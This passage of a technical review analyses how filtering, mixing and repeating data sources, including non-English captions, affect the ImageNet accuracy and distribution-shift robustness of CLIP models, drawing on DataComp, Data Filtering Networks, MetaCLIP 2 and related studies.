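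The best-known result from this experiment is a 4.3-point gain on ImageNet, from 57.8% to 62.1%, which matches the run that included each outside pair twice. The predicted column below is for checking whether robustness changed too. It starts from the filtered pool's result and follows a line with the same slope of 0.88.

| Added to the filtered pool | ImageNet | Shifts, predicted | Shifts, measured |
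|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8 | – | 47.4 |
| Four sources, once | 60.9 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Four sources, twice | 62.1 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Four sources, six times | 63.5 | 52.6 | 51.5 |
| Five sources, six times | 62.0 | 51.2 | 51.9 |

The measured values are within about a point of the predictions, some above and some below. Shifted accuracy rose roughly as much as expected from the better ImageNet score, so the outside data mostly moved the model along its line.

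This is compatible with dilution, which limits how far a mixture's line can rise but not how far up that line a model gets. The line may not have moved much in either direction, because the outside pairs made up only about a fifth of the training set when counted once. The outside sources also differ in their strengths. YFCC is weak on renditions and RedCaps is strong on ObjectNet, and an average over six tests blends these effects.

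The five-source version replaces the Shutterstock photographs with a 15-million-pair Shutterstock sample and adds the LAION sample. With ten copies of the outside pairs, it scored 62.1% on ImageNet and 52.0% on the shifts. The four-source version with two copies scored the same on ImageNet but 50.9% on the shifts. LAION and Shutterstock's illustrations would both supply more renditions, which may explain the gain on the shifts.

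At the xlarge scale, outside data matters less. The same four sources raise ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 77.6% at best, and accuracy under distribution shift from 65.5% to 67.1%. Counted once, they make up less than 3% of the training pairs. Filtering the pool more strictly, without any outside data, raises accuracy more, to 79.2% on ImageNet and 67.9% under distribution shift.

Repeating the outside sources can also lower the average over all 38 tests while ImageNet accuracy stays above its starting point. At the xlarge scale, adding them once raised the average from 65.0% to 65.9%, but including them six times lowered it to 64.9%, and eighteen times to 64.3%. Gadre and colleagues used the outside sources without further preprocessing, so any near-duplicates of test images in them would have remained.

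### Whether filtering raises the line

Gadre and colleagues got their best results by combining a CLIP-score filter with an image-based filter. For the latter, they grouped the images with suitable English captions into 100,000 clusters and kept only clusters that were the nearest match for at least one ImageNet training image.

Theorem 3 in Nguyen and colleagues' model gives reason to expect that filtering with a more robust model makes a line steeper. DataComp allows a rough check. On the probit scale, a straight line through the two unfiltered models, one large and one xlarge, predicts the shifted accuracy of the filtered ones. Gadre and colleagues did not make this calculation either; it is based on the published accuracies.

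| Scale and filter | ImageNet | Shifts, predicted | Shifts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, none | 45.9 | – | 37.8 |
| Large, CLIP score | 57.8 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Large, image and CLIP score | 63.1 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| Xlarge, none | 72.3 | – | 61.2 |
| Xlarge, CLIP score | 76.4 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
| Xlarge, image and CLIP score | 79.2 | 68.2 | 67.9 |

Filtering raises both accuracies substantially, but no filtered model rises clearly above the line. The largest deviation is downwards, by 1.8 points.

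A line through two models fits them exactly whatever the true trend, and these two differ in image encoder as well as amount of data. Six large-scale models that share one encoder give a better baseline. They were trained on the whole unfiltered pool or on random subsets of it, down to 1%. Their line predicts 48.4% for the CLIP-score filter and 53.2% for the combined filter, so both filtered models fall slightly further below this line than below the first. Five of the six models score between 43% and 46% on ImageNet, so the slope depends heavily on the model trained on the 1% subset, which scores 13.5%. The predictions for the filtered models are also extrapolations beyond the range of the six.

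Still, both baselines lead to the same conclusion, and Gadre and colleagues found that their models followed a reliable trend whichever filter they used. All of these models lie above the trend for ImageNet classifiers. Filtering web data in these ways evidently makes CLIP more accurate without noticeably improving its robustness at a given accuracy.

Among the main filters, the image-based filter on its own falls furthest below the line from the random subsets. It reaches 57.2% on ImageNet and 45.4% on the shifts, where the line predicts 47.9%. This is unsurprising because the filter selects images that resemble the reference test set, which should help more with ImageNet than with sketches or odd viewpoints.

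These results do not refute Theorem 3, which requires a filtering model that is more robust than models trained on the unfiltered data. The CLIP scores here came from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model, which gets 75.5% on ImageNet and 64.9% on the shifts. The line through the two unfiltered models predicts 64.4% on the shifts at that ImageNet accuracy. With a lead of only 0.5 points, the theorem implies almost no gain from the filter.

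The benchmark also gives evidence on whether small experiments can guide large ones. Filter rankings by ImageNet accuracy at the small scale have a correlation of 0.81 with those at the large scale, where the budget is a hundred times as big. But the combined filter, which was the best of the main filters at the three larger scales, did worse than the CLIP score alone at the small scale, so a builder who tested only there would have rejected it.

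### Using a good source as a filter

One can train a CLIP model on a clean source and use it to select pairs from a web crawl, instead of adding the clean source to the crawl. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) studied which models filter well. They used each candidate to select a dataset from DataComp's medium pool, trained a new CLIP model on the selection, and measured the new model's ImageNet accuracy.

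A filter's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of the quality of the data it selected. One model that scored about 30 points lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP selected equally good data. The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. The researchers trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC-12M, replacing a growing share with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. The filters' ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but even a small portion of unfiltered training data sharply reduced the quality of the data they selected, leaving it only slightly better than the raw pool.

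This differs from the gradual change in robustness that Nguyen and colleagues saw when they varied the ratio of YFCC to LAION. But their experiment measured how well a model picks the right class name from a fixed list, while this one measures how well a model filters out mismatched pairs by giving them low scores. A model trained on mismatched pairs as if they were correct has learned to score such pairs higher.

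Fang and colleagues built their best filter by training a small CLIP model on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then continuing to train it on ImageNet and two captioning datasets. The filter selected about 2 billion pairs from the 12.8-billion-pair pool. A ViT-L/14 trained on those pairs reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 68.8% on the distribution shifts.

Adding the 357 million verified pairs to this training set barely changed the results, which were 81.3% and 69.1%. When the researchers instead added the verified pairs to data selected by OpenAI's CLIP, the model reached only 77.4% and 65.4%. The verified pairs were therefore more useful for filtering other data than as additional training data, at least for a builder who also has a huge pool to select from.

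Public data can replace OpenAI's private data for training a filter. A filter trained on CC-12M, Shutterstock and an earlier 3-million-pair version of Conceptual Captions matched OpenAI's ViT-B/32 at the medium scale and slightly beat it at the large scale, where its data produced a model that scored 59.1% on ImageNet, compared with 57.8% for OpenAI's filter.

Training the filter further on ImageNet and the captioning datasets gives a clearer sign of the pull towards the filtering model that Theorem 3 describes. At the large scale, this improved the filter and raised the resulting model's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% and its shifted accuracy from 50.8% to 54.0%. Moving along a line with slope 0.88 would have brought shifted accuracy to about 55.9%, so effective robustness fell somewhat.

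Training on ImageNet directly would be worse for robustness than using it to tune the filter. When Fang and colleagues added ImageNet's images to the training set, accuracy rose sharply on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 but did not improve on ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R. The tuned filter improved accuracy on all of them, presumably because the training images still came from the varied web pool.

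### When weaker data pays

DataComp sets the number of training samples equal to the size of the pool, which favours strict filters. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) used DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs but varied the length of training. They compared the unfiltered pool with the roughly 10% of pairs that pass a filter like LAION's. After 128 million samples, the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool did better.

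By then the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, and each unfiltered pair only three or four times. To describe how repeated data loses its value, Goyal and colleagues start from a standard formula for the error y after n samples:

y = a·nᵇ + d

The exponent b is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls. The constant d is the error that no amount of data removes. For repeated data, they let the exponent shrink with each pass. On pass k + 1 it becomes

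bₖ₊₁ = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats after which the data is half as useful. They sorted the pool by quality and fitted these constants separately to the best tenth, the second tenth and so on. For ImageNet error, b was about −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth.

When equally large groups of pairs are combined, their exponents are averaged, and the half-life τ of each is multiplied by the number of groups. Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 4 for both the best tenth of the data and the fourth-best tenth. If the model trains on the best tenth alone, the exponent starts at −0.18 and weakens to −0.09 by the fifth pass. If it trains on both tenths, the exponent starts at −0.14. After the same number of samples, the model is on its third pass through the doubled set, and the exponent is about −0.12. Adding the weaker data therefore makes samples less useful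 early in training but more useful later.

The formula's constants were fitted only to single groups, but it also predicted the results of combining them. For ImageNet, its predictions favored using the best tenth of the data for up to about 100 million samples, the best fifth for 100 to 350 million, and the best 30% beyond that. Like the ensembles of Nguyen and colleagues, the formula predicts a mixture's performance from its parts, but it predicts accuracy rather than the slope of a robustness trend.

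The crossing point of 450 million samples is specific to this pool. Contrastive training compares pairs with one another, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues expect that with a larger pool, repetition might become harmful much later. At DataComp's xlarge scale, training on the 1.4 billion pairs kept by the combined filter still clearly beats training on the unfiltered pool, even though the model sees each filtered pair about nine times.

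The same trade-off applies to whole sources. If Shutterstock is the best source for sketches, training on it alone makes sense only until the model has seen its images too many times. After that, new pairs from a less robust source may improve sketch accuracy more than another pass through Shutterstock would.

### Other languages as sources

Much of the web data that filters discard has non-English captions. One language detector classified about half of DataComp's large pool as English. Keeping only that half raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 50.0% and accuracy under distribution shift from 37.8% to 41.4%. Gadre and colleagues found that subsets with higher CLIP scores had a larger share of English captions, so filtering by CLIP score favors English even without a language detector.

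All of the ImageNet tests use English class names, so the filter's preference for English captions is expected. But when the filter rejects a caption in another language, it also discards the image. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) translates the captions into English before filtering. Training on the best-scoring translated pairs gave better results than training on the best-scoring original pairs, and this also held with OpenAI's CLIP as the filter. The gain required scoring the entire pool again after translation, so it seems to come largely from pairs that the filter had rejected in their original language, and less from better wording of the pairs it had already accepted.

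Training on the original languages is harder. *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) describes a "curse of multilinguality," in which improving a fixed-size model's text representations for some languages worsens them for others. This resembles the limited-capacity explanation of the effects of data mixing, and it suggests that the problem should be smaller in larger models.

Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MetaCLIP 2* with pairs from the worldwide web, about 44% of them in English. The dataset has 5 billion pairs, according to the conference slides. The researchers matched each caption against a list of concepts in its own language, drawn from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, and limited how many pairs the most common concepts could contribute. They did not score pairs with an existing CLIP model.

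The table compares their models on ImageNet and on GLDv2, a test of landmark recognition for which they report only the larger encoder, ViT-H/14.

| Image encoder | Training data | Samples seen | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5 | – |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8 | – |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4 | 52.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | Other languages | 17 billion | 71.4 | 68.6 |
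| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.0 |

Adding other languages lowered ImageNet accuracy unless the encoder was large and trained for longer. The runs with 29 billion samples contain as many English samples as the English-only runs, plus the other languages. In these runs, the extra languages lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for the smaller encoder and raised it by 0.9 for the larger one. When the total stayed at 13 billion, so that other languages displaced English pairs, the larger encoder lost 0.9 points.

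Chuang and colleagues conclude that English and non-English data help each other once the model and training run are large enough. But they did not train an English-only model on 29 billion samples as a control, and longer training on English alone might also have raised ImageNet accuracy. The landmark results are stronger evidence for the value of other languages because they rose by 13 points with no additional training.

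At 13 billion samples, the worldwide mixture loses only a tenth of the gap between English and other languages on ImageNet, while it gains four fifths of the gap on landmarks. LAION's photographs and renditions show the same disproportionate interpolation. Chuang and colleagues report these accuracies but not a robustness trend.

How the languages are combined also affects accuracy. With a small encoder, an English-only model scored 67.5% on ImageNet. The worldwide model scored 61.1% when the English limit on common concepts was applied to every language, because that limit was too high to restrain common concepts in languages with less data. Setting a separate limit for each language recovered 3.6 of the 6.4 lost points.

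### Mixing kinds of training data

Recent benchmarks have moved from CLIP to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. For *DataComp-VLM*, Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) assembled 160 datasets of four types: images with captions, documents that interleave images and text, plain text, and instruction-following examples. Participants choose the training data for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and up to 52 tests measure the trained models' performance.

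Farina and colleagues found that mixing mattered more than filtering. Mixtures with a large share of instruction data outperformed mixtures dominated by captions by a growing margin as models and training sets got larger. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on their best dataset scored 63.6% on 33 core tests, 5.4 points more than with the previous best open dataset.

This is consistent with the 2022 advice, because "mixing" here means combining different types of data. Captions and instructions teach a model different skills, and its tests require several of them, so no single type of data could be enough. Nguyen and colleagues mixed sources of a single type, images with captions, and measured effective robustness, which cannot be inferred from a high average over 33 tests.

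*DecoupleMix* (2026) similarly criticises vision-language research for relying too much on quality filtering and neglecting the diversity and difficulty of the data. It scores each candidate dataset as a whole before deciding how much of it to use, which resembles Nguyen and colleagues' advice to test sources separately first. For CLIP, *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining* (2026) lets users choose the balance of concepts in each training batch to suit their tasks.

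Diversity can also help within a filtered web pool. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports benefits from favouring the pairs its filter rates most likely to be good while keeping the mixture diverse. It used DataComp's small pool, but only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs were still available to download. The loss of pairs over time makes new results on the benchmark slightly harder to compare with old ones.

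Nguyen's 2026 dissertation keeps the finding that a mixture of sources is less robust than the best single source, and argues for designing diversity into the training data rather than simply adding sources. For example, adding non-English pairs to a training set lowered the smaller MetaCLIP 2 model's accuracy on ImageNet, whereas translating and rescoring the captions added images without adding languages.
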